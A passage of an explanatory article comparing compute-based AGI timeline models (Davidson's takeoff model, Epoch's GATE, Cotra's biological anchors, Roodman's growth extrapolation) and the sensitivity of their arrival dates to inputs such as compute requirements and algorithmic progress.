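Suppose AI has automated all software research and runs on fixed hardware. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that developers can run. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than compensate for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress accelerates. Davidson's value of 1.25 is just above this threshold, and he gives a temporary acceleration of this kind about a 65% chance. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Ho and Whitfill later found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though the data are limited.

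Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could accelerate before full automation, with human labour and compute held constant. Their condition is

r × a × b > 1

Here a is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and b is the percentage rise in capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Capabilities are measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

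They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On their scale b is about 6.5, so progress accelerates by itself only if a exceeds 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that a has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they also find that a has been rising.

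The conclusion depends heavily on r. When r is 1.2, the threshold is 13%, and when r is 1.9, it is 8%, which is below their estimate of 9%. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%.

The 9% figure may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate a, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 9%, companies would have to spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but the starting share is unknown and was probably tiny. The 0.15 to 0.3 multiplier comes from a 2023 study, so it may be too low for more capable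 agents.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They regard the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model.

Feedback can bring AGI forward without crossing the threshold. With r at 1 and a at 9%, the product in the condition is about 0.59. If those values held and human labour and experiment compute kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would gradually approach 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times, its rate without feedback. With a at 3%, it would approach only about 1.2 times that rate. The difference is large enough to move a forecast by years, even though progress would not be accelerating by itself in either case.

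## Models in which investment responds to expected returns

In Davidson's model, investors react once AI can readily automate about 6% of economic tasks, and spending then grows at rates he chose. In an economic growth model, agents instead decide how much to invest by comparing what they give up now with what they expect to gain. The model therefore calculates investment, which can rise years before the AI that justifies it exists.

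GATE applies this approach to AI. Each year its imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides each year's computing capacity between training AI and running it. Epoch's program starts from a guess at the whole 160-year plan and adjusts it step by step until it finds no further improvement.

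### The saving decision

The planner maximises the discounted value of consumption per person, c:

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year by default), n is population growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (1.45 by default).

In standard growth theory, an investment is worthwhile only if its return exceeds β + η × g, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return is about 9% when growth is 3% a year and 34% when growth is 20%. Expecting rapid growth is therefore a reason to save less, because people will soon be rich anyway. The planner invests heavily only because the returns to automation exceed even this higher required return.

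### From investment to effective compute

GATE tracks the effective compute C that the whole world can use in a year, which changes according to

dC/dt = C × g − δ × C + I × H × S

The first term is the gain from better software, which improves at rate g and benefits every chip already installed. The second is depreciation, with δ at 30% a year. The third is the contribution of new chips, where I is the money spent on them after adjustment costs, H is FLOP per dollar and S is software efficiency. Better hardware therefore helps only when new chips are bought. Research raises H and S up to fixed ceilings, following semi-endogenous equations like Davidson's.

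Adjustment costs represent the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres quickly. Let x be the chips added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock. With the default settings in *GATE*, the average price paid, relative to the normal price, is

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

Just replacing worn-out chips (x = 0.3) costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs 10 times as much as normal, and adding twice that number costs 39 times as much.

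These costs limit how much investment can change the arrival date. The default run starts with computing capacity of roughly 10²⁸ FLOP a year and hardware that provides 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. From there, raising chip spending a hundredfold, from $200 billion to $20 trillion a year, buys only four times as many chips in the first year. If both levels of spending continued for five years while hardware improved at its initial rate, the larger budget would produce a chip stock 28 times as large, a gain of 1.4 orders of magnitude.

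### From compute to automated work

With GATE's default settings, AI can automate 10% of tasks today, and automating 100% requires 10^36.5 FLOP. The share begins to rise about 5.9 orders of magnitude below that requirement.

Running AI for longer reduces the training compute needed for full automation. By default, up to 10⁵ times as much running compute can replace 10^2.5 times as much training compute, so a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough. But the longer running time increases the compute needed to replace each worker. An AI needs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP a year to replace one worker on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. If it can do the hardest task only by running for as long as the model allows, it needs 10²⁹. A planner with 10³⁴ FLOP a year could then replace only 100,000 workers on that task, so full automation becomes possible before there is enough compute to do it on a large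 scale.

Human and AI labour on each task add up, and GATE combines the tasks into one measure of effective labour:

effective labour = [∫ Tᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the labour on task i. As in Davidson's function for research, ρ is negative (−0.65 by default), so tasks that receive little labour limit the total, which economists call a Baumol effect. World output is then proportional to labour^0.65 × capital^0.35.

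If AI labour is plentiful and people can move freely to the remaining tasks, effective labour is proportional to 1/(1−f)^2.54, where f is the automated share. The table uses this formula with the default inputs. The last two columns give the largest possible increase over the starting point of 10%.

| Share AI can automate | Training run needed (FLOP, 2025 software) | Effective labour | Output with no extra capital |
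|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.9x | 1.5x |
| 50% | 5 × 10³⁰ | 4.4x | 2.6x |
| 70% | 10³² | 16x | 6x |
| 90% | 2 × 10³³ | 260x | 38x |
| 100% | 10³⁴ | No limit from human labour | No limit from human labour |

Most of the gain comes late, but the early gains are already large by historical standards.

### One default run

World output in the model starts at $110 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner immediately invests about $25 trillion, or 24% of output, in AI. Epoch's announcement three months earlier gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion. By the cost formula above, spending $20 trillion on chips would expand the stock of chips almost sixfold in a year.

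The planner also concentrates computing capacity in one training run. The largest run at the start uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 0.5% of what the world's AI chips can do in a year, because many developers and users share the chips. GATE has a single continuous run and no competing companies, so the planner can make the run a hundred times larger within a year by using half of the starting capacity. This brings the run close to 10²⁸ FLOP, where automation starts to rise.

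Potlogea and Ho report that world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the model, though they consider this extremely unlikely in reality. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can automate 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% a year requires AI that can automate 50–70% of tasks. The 23% figure is less surprising given the table, which shows that output could grow about that fast without any extra capital if the automated share went from 10% to 30% in two years.

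### The date of full automation

The text of the GATE paper gives no calendar year for full automation. The 2034 date comes from the AI Futures Project, which attributes it to a run with median parameters. When Epoch announced GATE, it wrote that even under conservative assumptions the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks "within two decades". It also described the economic gains as arriving over roughly a decade. The two-decade figure is based on conservative assumptions, so it is consistent with a median run that reaches full automation in nine years.

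A rough reconstruction supports a date in the mid-2030s. Suppose chip spending starts at $20 trillion and grows 20% a year, while annual research spending rises to $1 trillion for hardware and $500 billion for software. Under the default equations, the chip stock grows by about 4 orders of magnitude in ten years, and software improves by just under 2. World capacity then reaches about 10³⁴ FLOP a year, enough for the final training run in about 2035. The model's planner would choose a somewhat different spending path, but the default inputs can clearly produce a date of 2034.

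In the same calculation, if chip spending stayed at $20 trillion instead of growing with the economy, full automation would come only about a year later. Investment brings the date forward mainly because the planner spends a fifth of world output at the start, before AI has generated the returns to cover it. Growth also raises investment in GATE, but this feedback is weak because rapid expansion is so expensive.

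The requirement may also be too high. Epoch took 10^36.5 from Cotra's report, which assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures software relative to the start of 2025, and the GATE paper mentions no conversion between the two. At the rates of algorithmic progress considered earlier, converting the figure would lower it by 1.5 to 2.4 orders of magnitude and bring full automation forward by roughly four to six years. This apparent mismatch is separate from any doubts about the biology behind the figure.

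### Foresight and caution

The planner in the default run knows exactly how much compute it will take to automate each task. Potlogea and Ho explain the huge early investment by the size of the potential gain. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do the work that earns much of that. AI labour can also multiply, so the total gain could be much larger than present wages. Heavy investment is therefore worthwhile even if it only brings full automation forward.

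Epoch offers an optional version in which the planner is uncertain which of several curves is correct. The curves agree at first, but some level off before full automation. The planner can find out whether the true curve levels off only by training a larger AI. This uncertainty discourages early investment because the planner dislikes risk and can wait for more information.

Potlogea and Ho tried a version with a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also lowered the productivity of research in the model, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Together, these changes reduced initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. The research change alone had little effect, probably because most of the money goes to chips. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* (2025) later reported more than a fifth of output even under uncertainty, so the share evidently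 varies with the settings or the year.

Adjustment costs reduce the delay caused by cutting investment from 24% to 15% of output. Under the default cost formula, spending about 38% less on chips in the first year buys only about 12% fewer of them. This kind of uncertainty changes predicted spending far more than the predicted arrival date.

Another option prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, which lowers the exponent in the formula for effective labour from 2.54 to 1.54. With all three restraints, Potlogea and Ho still found growth of 12% a year when AI could automate 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation. However, all versions assume that AI can eventually do every task.

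### Predicted and actual investment

Epoch's starting estimate for actual investment is $200 billion a year, based on spending by the major AI firms in 2024. The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is 125 times that amount. OpenAI's Stargate project, a commitment to invest $500 billion over several years, equals only 2% of the planner's 2025 figure.

Actual spending in 2026 was still far below the planner's level. Even if all AI investment had grown fourfold a year from $200 billion in 2024, as fast as Anthropic's compute spending, it would have reached $3.2 trillion in 2026, about an eighth of what the planner spends in 2025.

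Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap. Companies may expect regulation or special taxes on their profits, robots for physical work may prove expensive, and investors may be reluctant to bet on something unprecedented. They also allow that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see, but still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

Real investors' caution seems to be weak evidence about whether the planner's forecast of automation is right. Epoch itself calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task. The planner also owns all the chips, receives all the benefits and can redirect a quarter of world output without persuading a lender. Real investors have none of these advantages, so they might invest less even if they expected the same automation.

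GATE's adjustment costs appear to be too high. With GATE's starting stock, the default formula implies that growing the stock about 3.3-fold in one year, the recent worldwide rate, would cost about $1.8 trillion. That is nine times Epoch's figure for investment in 2024. Either expansion costs less than the formula implies or GATE's starting stock is too high. If the formula is at fault, the 2034 date assumes both far too much spending and too high a cost for rapid growth, and these errors partly cancel.

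### Two reviews

Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by the economist Ben Golub and by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Golub praises GATE for distinguishing software improvements, which help all chips, from hardware improvements, which help only new ones. He also approves of the model's serious treatment of human bottlenecks.

Golub's only stated disagreement is with describing AI workers as labour that accumulates. He thinks algorithms, software and specialised hardware accumulate, while AI workers start and stop as needed. He lists the fixed value of ρ as a significant limitation for later work to address. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. A single constant can't represent that change, which Golub thinks could alter the model's qualitative predictions. He also questions GATE's assumption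 that larger models need less compute to do a hard task, since developers generally charge more per token for their largest models. The assumption could still hold if larger models need fewer tokens, but he asks Epoch to state this explicitly.

Golub's remarks on investment bear most directly on the arrival date. If markets were complete and competitive, they would choose the same plan as the planner, except that they would not account for the benefits of research that spill over to others. He recommends adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to the model, which could greatly affect timelines. Companies might even invest more than the planner if they hope to win a monopoly. Epoch's optional research penalty accounts only for underinvestment.

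Greenblatt argues in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that GATE predicts progress that is too slow. In his view, it explains better than earlier models how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories, but it effectively leaves out superhuman performance, including AI that does research better than people or builds chip factories faster. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He adds that GATE doesn't treat research experiments as a separate use of compute, although he thinks developers spend more on them than on training AI or running it for useful work.

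The equations support his point about research. By default, the rate of software progress rises with research spending to the power of 0.14, so at a given level of software, making progress ten times as fast would take about 14 million times as much money. In a footnote, Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

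Potlogea and Ho respond to criticism in general terms, without naming either reviewer. Sceptics think GATE leaves out slow adoption and the need for robots, while some AI researchers think it leaves out rapid self-improvement. Potlogea and Ho take this disagreement as a reason for moderate confidence in both directions. But the two criticisms concern different parts of the model, so they need not cancel out. If both are right, AI that can do every cognitive task will arrive before GATE's date, and the automation of physical work will arrive after it.

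Epoch also left out AI's effect on general productivity, meaning how much the same labour and capital can produce. Epoch acknowledges that this omission may make its estimates of the economic effects too low. Including the productivity effect could produce hyperbolic growth, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. That would make the planner's problem of maximising future consumption hard to solve.

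### Growth models without a compute requirement

Hyperbolic growth is the basis of a much older kind of forecast. Epoch AI's review of timeline models distinguishes an inside view, built from detailed data on matters such as compute and algorithms, from an outside view, built from broad historical patterns. David Roodman's 2020 extrapolation of world output takes the outside view. He fitted a random version of the following equation to estimates of world output since about 10,000 BC:

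dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, output grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite after a finite number of years. Roodman's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047.

The fitted curve breaks down in 2047, when it implies infinite output, which no economy can produce. One can read this as a sign that some transformation should happen earlier, but the equation has no term for AI or compute, so a worldwide halt to chip production would not change the forecast. The date's closeness to Cotra's median of about 2050 therefore does not confirm her estimate of the compute required.

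The curve also fits recent decades poorly. In the version without randomness, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years remaining until the explosion). If B is one half, an explosion in 2047 implies growth of about 7% a year in 2020, more than twice the usual rate of about 3%. Someone who gives recent growth more weight than ancient growth would expect the explosion later, if at all.

Task-based models of automation are closer to GATE, since they too divide work into tasks that machines gradually take over. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this approach in 2018 to study AI and economic growth. In many such models the pace of automation is an assumption, which can replace a compute requirement. For example, if AI automated 2% of the remaining tasks each year, effective labour would grow about 5% a year indefinitely, given GATE's value of ρ and plentiful AI labour. The automated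 share would approach 100% but never reach it, so the model would give no date for full automation.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Potlogea and Ho cite, estimates that AI will raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. He too starts from an estimate of how much work AI will affect in that period. He calculates the value of that amount of automation and doesn't forecast when AI will be able to do the rest of the work, so his result is compatible with full automation in 2040 or never. A task-based model yields an arrival date only if someone supplies a schedule for automation, and GATE's schedule comes from its compute requirement.

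## Which inputs move the date most

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when someone changes its inputs. Forecasters have tested compute-based models in three ways:

- They change one input at a time, from a low value to a high one, and leave the others at their best guesses.
- They vary all the inputs together in a Monte Carlo analysis and look at the spread of dates.
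- They replace a model's inputs with values from another source, such as newer data, and run it again.

Changing one input at a time gives results that are easy to interpret, but they can mislead when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose developers are 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of the compute AGI requires and gain half an OOM a year, so AGI is 20 years away. Halving the gap brings the date forward by 10 years, and so does doubling the growth rate. Doing both brings it forward by 15 years, not the 20 you would get by adding the two effects.

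The method can also miss an important input. Suppose developers gain one OOM a year, AGI needs 6 more OOMs, and a shortage of chips will stop growth after 8. Raising that limit from 8 to 12 OOMs doesn't change the arrival date, so the limit looks irrelevant. But if AGI needs 10 more OOMs, it never arrives under the lower limit and arrives in ten years under the higher one.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the effect of one input depends strongly on the values of the others, so no single number describes how much automation matters. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the time from 20% to 100% automation with and without AI's help in research and the economy. With best-guess inputs, that help shortens the transition from 14 years to 5. The reduction is only half a year with aggressive inputs and nearly 20 years with conservative ones.

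### Davidson's ranking

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tests the importance of each input by moving it from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He lists the seven most important inputs in order. The last column of the table gives each input's effect on the arrival date, as a number where he estimates one and otherwise as a direction.

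| Rank | Input | Davidson's best guess | Effect on the arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement for AGI | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2038 at 10³³ FLOP, 2044 at 10³⁶, 2050 at 10³⁹ |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs, with 1 to 8 plausible | Earlier if the gap is wider |
| 3 | Loss from doing research in parallel (λ) | About 2/3 | Later if more work is duplicated |
| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 | Earlier if returns are higher |
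| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Slightly easier | Earlier if research is easier |
| 6 | How far unautomated tasks hold back research (ρ) | −0.5 | Later if they hold it back more |
| 7 | How much training compute longer running time can replace | 1 to 3 OOMs | About 5 years earlier than with no replacement |

The ranking is for takeoff speed, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the arrival date. For example, a narrower effective FLOP gap makes takeoff faster, but it delays AGI if the compute requirement for AGI stays the same.

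The list also omits the current growth rates of compute and algorithms, which matter less for takeoff because by the time it starts, investors have reacted and AI is doing part of the research. These rates have a much larger effect on how long it takes to reach takeoff. Davidson estimates that assuming faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years, and he describes the rate he used as conservative.

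The dates for different requirements suggest that each extra OOM adds about two years. However, Davidson also changed the gap, using 3 OOMs for the lowest requirement and 6 for the highest, which makes the dates less spread out than if only the requirement had changed. The pairing is still sensible, because AGI that is harder to train is probably also further beyond AI that can do a fifth of the work. Epoch AI, which wrote the code and ran the simulations, calls the whole exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

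### Changing everything at once

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis allows for these relationships by correlating the requirement with the gap. It also correlates growth in the different kinds of investment, since higher spending on software research will probably come with higher spending on chips. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which would make the earliest and latest dates too extreme.

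He ran the analysis twice, with different distributions for the requirement. The table gives the year in which AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Percentile | Median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |

Lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude (OOMs) makes the median arrival date almost ten years earlier, again about two years per OOM. But it moves the 10th percentile by less than three years and the 80th by 26. The late dates come mostly from runs with a high requirement, slow growth or both, and each OOM takes longer to cross when growth is slow. The requirement therefore affects the date most when the other inputs already imply a late arrival.

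When the model came out, Kokotajlo tried a still lower median requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He had that figure in mind when he wrote a story about the near future almost two years earlier, and he wanted to see whether the model would reproduce the story. He also suggested, as optional changes, doubling the returns to software research to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better, and narrowing the gap to 2 orders of magnitude, because a low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap.

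With Kokotajlo's inputs, Davidson's model has AI automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by a singularity in mid-2028, close to what Kokotajlo's story implied. The original settings give 2040, about 12 years later. Someone who expected AGI in the 2020s could therefore accept the structure of Davidson's model and disagree only about its inputs. The result isn't independent evidence for 2028, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to match a view he already held.

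### Crox's re-run

John Crox's 2025 update is more informative because he ran his two main changes both separately and together. He replaced the model's growth rates with ones based on Epoch's data, and he lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP on the basis of what AI systems could do in 2024. The model then gave these dates for full automation:

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
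|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth rates from Epoch's data | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone moves the date by a little over five years, and the lower requirement alone moves it by eight. Together they move it by about 11 years, less than the sum of about 13.

The missing two years are an interaction like the one in the first example above. With the lower requirement, developers have 3.7 fewer OOMs to cover. Those OOMs would have taken eight years at the original growth rates but take only about six at the faster rates, so removing them saves about two years less. Equivalently, faster growth saves less time once the requirement is lower, a little over three years, because fewer OOMs remain.

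The share of the shift that each change explains therefore depends on which one comes first. Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates, which is right if one changes them first, because they then account for five of the 11 years. If one lowers the requirement first, the growth rates account for less than a third. Averaging the two orders gives about four years to growth and seven to the requirement, so the requirement moved the date more in this model.

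Neither date in the bottom row is Crox's headline date of 2030. That is the mean across three scenarios that he worked out mostly in spreadsheets, with financial limits on compute growth:

- In the aggressive scenario, 2024 systems could automate 10% of AI research tasks, full automation is 4.5 OOMs beyond 1%, and growth doesn't slow. AI can do everything by the end of 2026.
- The central scenario uses 2.5% and 6 OOMs, with a modest slowdown, and gives 2027 or 2028.
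- The conservative scenario uses 1% and 8 OOMs, with a serious slowdown, and gives about 2035.

These scenarios change several inputs in the same direction, so they show a range of outcomes but not which input is responsible for it.

Even replacing a model's growth rates with measured ones takes judgement. To make software improve threefold a year, Crox left the returns to research at 1.25 and assumed research inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He could have matched that trend with higher returns and slower growth in inputs. Both versions would fit past progress, but their forecasts would differ because returns determine how much progress accelerates once AI does the research. By contrast, raising the growth of spending on semiconductors after investors react, from 19% to 40% a year, brought takeoff forward by only about four months.

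Crox's combined run and Kokotajlo's test give dates within months of each other, late and mid-2028 respectively, although their requirements differ by nearly three OOMs. Kokotajlo's much lower requirement offsets the original model's slower growth, so a correct date would not show that the inputs were correct. Measurements taken before then can distinguish the two versions, and Epoch's data on compute and algorithms fit Crox's growth rates better.

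### Where biological anchors went wrong

Scott Alexander explains the error differently in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and hardware prices well but "got killed on algorithmic progress". He argues that correcting this one input would have brought biological anchors very close to a forecast that still looked good six years later. Crox, he says, got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's growth numbers into Davidson's model.

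That last step is a mistake because the growth numbers alone give late 2034, and Crox reached earlier dates only by also lowering the requirement. But Alexander's main claim is about Cotra's model, which may respond differently.

Cotra's path averages 0.42 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year over the 12.5 OOMs needed to reach 10³⁶ FLOP. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year adds 0.36 OOMs to that rate. The table compares rough estimates of the effects of this correction, and of a requirement 3.7 OOMs lower, with Crox's results.

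| Change | Biological anchors (rough calculation) | Full Takeoff Model (Crox) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | 2040 |
| Faster growth | 2036 (algorithms only) | Late 2034 (compute and algorithms) |
| Requirement 3.7 OOMs lower | 2041 | 2032 |
| Both | 2031 | Late 2028 |

In Cotra's biological anchors model, correcting algorithmic progress moves the date by 14 years and lowering the compute requirement moves it by nine, so Alexander is right that algorithmic progress mattered more there. Crox's figures show that the requirement mattered more in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they describe different models.

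Feedback probably explains the reversal. In Cotra's model, slow algorithmic progress holds back effective compute every year until the crossing date. In Davidson's, investors and AI eventually raise the growth rate, so a low starting rate delays the crossing date by fewer years. With faster growth, the largest run also reaches his cap on its share of the world's chips sooner.

The evidence supports the correction to growth better than the correction to the compute requirement. Researchers can measure the growth of compute and, less precisely, of algorithms, and the data showed that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low. Nobody has yet observed how much compute AGI takes, so Crox's lower requirement relies much more on judgement. Crox calls the growth update uncontroversial and the change to the requirement more debatable. For someone who rejects the lower requirement, the relevant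 date from his re-run is late 2034, not 2028 or 2030.

### Two early criticisms

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can afford even an extremely expensive method. Nostalgebraist also questioned her forecast of algorithmic progress in passing, because she had done so little research on it.

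Alexander replies that a forecast always has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that Cotra's model is useful once they are granted. But her model also uses falling hardware prices to calculate the date. Compute per dollar grows 1.32-fold a year, which supplies 3.6 of the 12.5 OOMs of growth in effective compute between 2020 and 2050. Without that growth, and with everything else on Cotra's path unchanged, effective compute would not reach 10³⁶ until the late 2070s.

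Algorithmic progress has the same growth rate in her model, so removing it would cause the same delay. Nostalgebraist criticized this input only in passing, but the error there turned out to be larger than the one the critique focused on. Alexander accepts the general criticism that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two roughly guessed inputs.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected to Cotra's use of single values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. He thought she should have used distributions that change over time, and that the model was probably overconfident without them. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

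The simplified version of Cotra's mixture of anchors gives an estimate of the size of this effect. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, it reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and about 10% of the mixture lies below that. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches 6 × 10³³ FLOP, and about 40% lies below. A forecaster in 2020 who gave the faster rate a one-in-four chance would have put the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at about 18%, nearly double the figure from the slower rate alone. Errors in the growth rate also accumulate, so an error of 0.3 OOMs a year amounts to 3 OOMs after ten years and 9 after thirty.

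### How the range determines the ranking

Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these inputs might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. That depends on how wide the distribution for algorithmic progress would have been. An input fixed at one value can't affect the spread of results, however much the date depends on it, and the analysis will rank an input too low if its range is too narrow.

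The evidence Cotra cited in 2020 implied progress of about 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. Epoch later measured a rate of three times a year, well above even the fast end of that range. The next table applies several ranges to the rough version of Cotra's path, changing one input at a time. The dates for the widest range of requirements come from Davidson's comparison of the two models.

| Input | Range | Dates |
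|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Cotra's single value, 1.3x a year | 2050 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x to 1.9x a year, from the evidence cited in 2020 | 2042 to 2053 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.5x to 10x a year, from later estimates | 2030 to 2046 |
| Compute requirement | 10³⁵ to 10³⁷ FLOP | 2048 to 2054 |
| Compute requirement | 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP | 2043 to 2062 |

Within the same model, which input matters more depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the requirement. If they are sure of it to within one OOM, algorithmic progress matters more, even with the narrow 2020 range for algorithmic progress. If they allow three OOMs either way, the requirement matters more, even with the wide range from later estimates. Davidson's distribution for the requirement covers more than ten OOMs, which is part of the reason it comes first in his ranking.

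For most inputs, Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis draws half of the values from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value. It never draws a value outside those limits, so even 10,000 runs cannot show what would happen if the true value lay beyond them.

An input's importance also changes as AI develops. By late 2026, Crox's requirement was about 3.3 OOMs above the estimated 10²⁹ effective FLOP of the largest systems. Without further feedback, developers would close that gap in three years at 12-fold annual growth and in six at 3.6-fold. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ would leave a gap of 7 OOMs, which would take between six and a half and thirteen years to close. The choice of growth rate, which explains much of Cotra's error in 2020, therefore moves the date by only three years under Crox's requirement but still by about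 six under Davidson's.

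## How modellers adjust the output by judgement

While building a model, modellers use judgement to choose the weights on rival estimates, the range for each input and the probability that no affordable amount of compute would be enough. After running it, they may publish a different date because they think the model leaves something out.

A reader can easily undo an adjustment to the output if the modeller publishes the dates before and after it. Undoing a judgement about an input takes more work, because the reader has to find the input, choose another value and run the model again. Such judgements can also be hard to see, because the resulting number can look much like a measurement. Cotra started from published measurements of algorithmic progress and assumed a slower rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, warning that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much slower it should be.

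In her model, judgements about inputs were worth decades. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results of three sets of inputs from her report:

| Cotra's inputs | Probability by 2036 | Probability by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |

Any adjustment she made to the output was small by comparison. She reported a probability of about 15% for 2036, while her best-guess inputs gave 18%.

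### Cotra's 2022 update

Two years later, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, tripling the odds. The table lists her reasons for an earlier date first, in rough order of importance.

| Reason | Direction | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Automating most machine learning research would be enough to transform the world | Earlier | Milestone |
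| AI that does this may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so short training tasks may be enough | Earlier | Input (horizon length), as a result of the new milestone |
| A brain-sized language model deserves its own anchor, with a horizon of about 1 second instead of 32 | Earlier | Input (anchors and weights) |
| Investment in research responds to AI's success, and AI can do some of the research | Earlier | Neither: it changes the model's structure |
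| Deep learning kept improving with scale for two more years | Earlier | Input (the probability that scaling works, previously 80%) |
| Progress on some benchmarks beat forecasters' predictions | Earlier | Neither: the model made no clear near-term predictions to test |
| Hardware in 2020 provided nearly ten times as much useful compute per dollar as she had assumed | Earlier | Input |
| Large models need more training data than she had assumed | Later | Input |
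| Companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products | Later | Neither |

Cotra's most important reason for the ten-year shift changes the event she was forecasting. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do. She now thought an AI that sped up AI research manyfold would be enough, because the AI this research produced would soon automate the rest of science. Part of the shift therefore comes from the changed definition rather than from a correction to the 2020 forecast. Readers can't subtract that part because she doesn't say how many years each reason accounts for. One forum commenter who kept the original definition had a median of around 2045.

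Two of the corrections to inputs nearly cancel. The hardware correction multiplies the available compute by about 9, and the data correction multiplies the required compute by about the same factor. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law implies that data should grow in proportion to model size, whereas Cotra had used a power of 0.8. With DeepMind's ratio of 20 data points per parameter, her medium-horizon model would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ data points instead of 7 × 10¹⁴. Most of the shift must therefore come from her other reasons.

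Readers disagreed about whether the DeepMind result should delay the date. If the brain determines how large the model must be, a model of that size needs more data, which raises the compute requirement. But a better balance between size and data can only lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

The new distribution also has an odd shape. The probability of arrival rises by 1.25 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030, by more than 3 points a year in the 2030s, and by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Commenters questioned the slow start and the sudden drop after 2040. One reply defended the drop by arguing that developers could not keep increasing their spending so quickly for that long. That would justify a gradual decline, but a sharp one makes sense only if the forecaster knows roughly when the spending boom will end. Cotra expected her numbers to be volatile.

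### Davidson, Lifland and Kokotajlo

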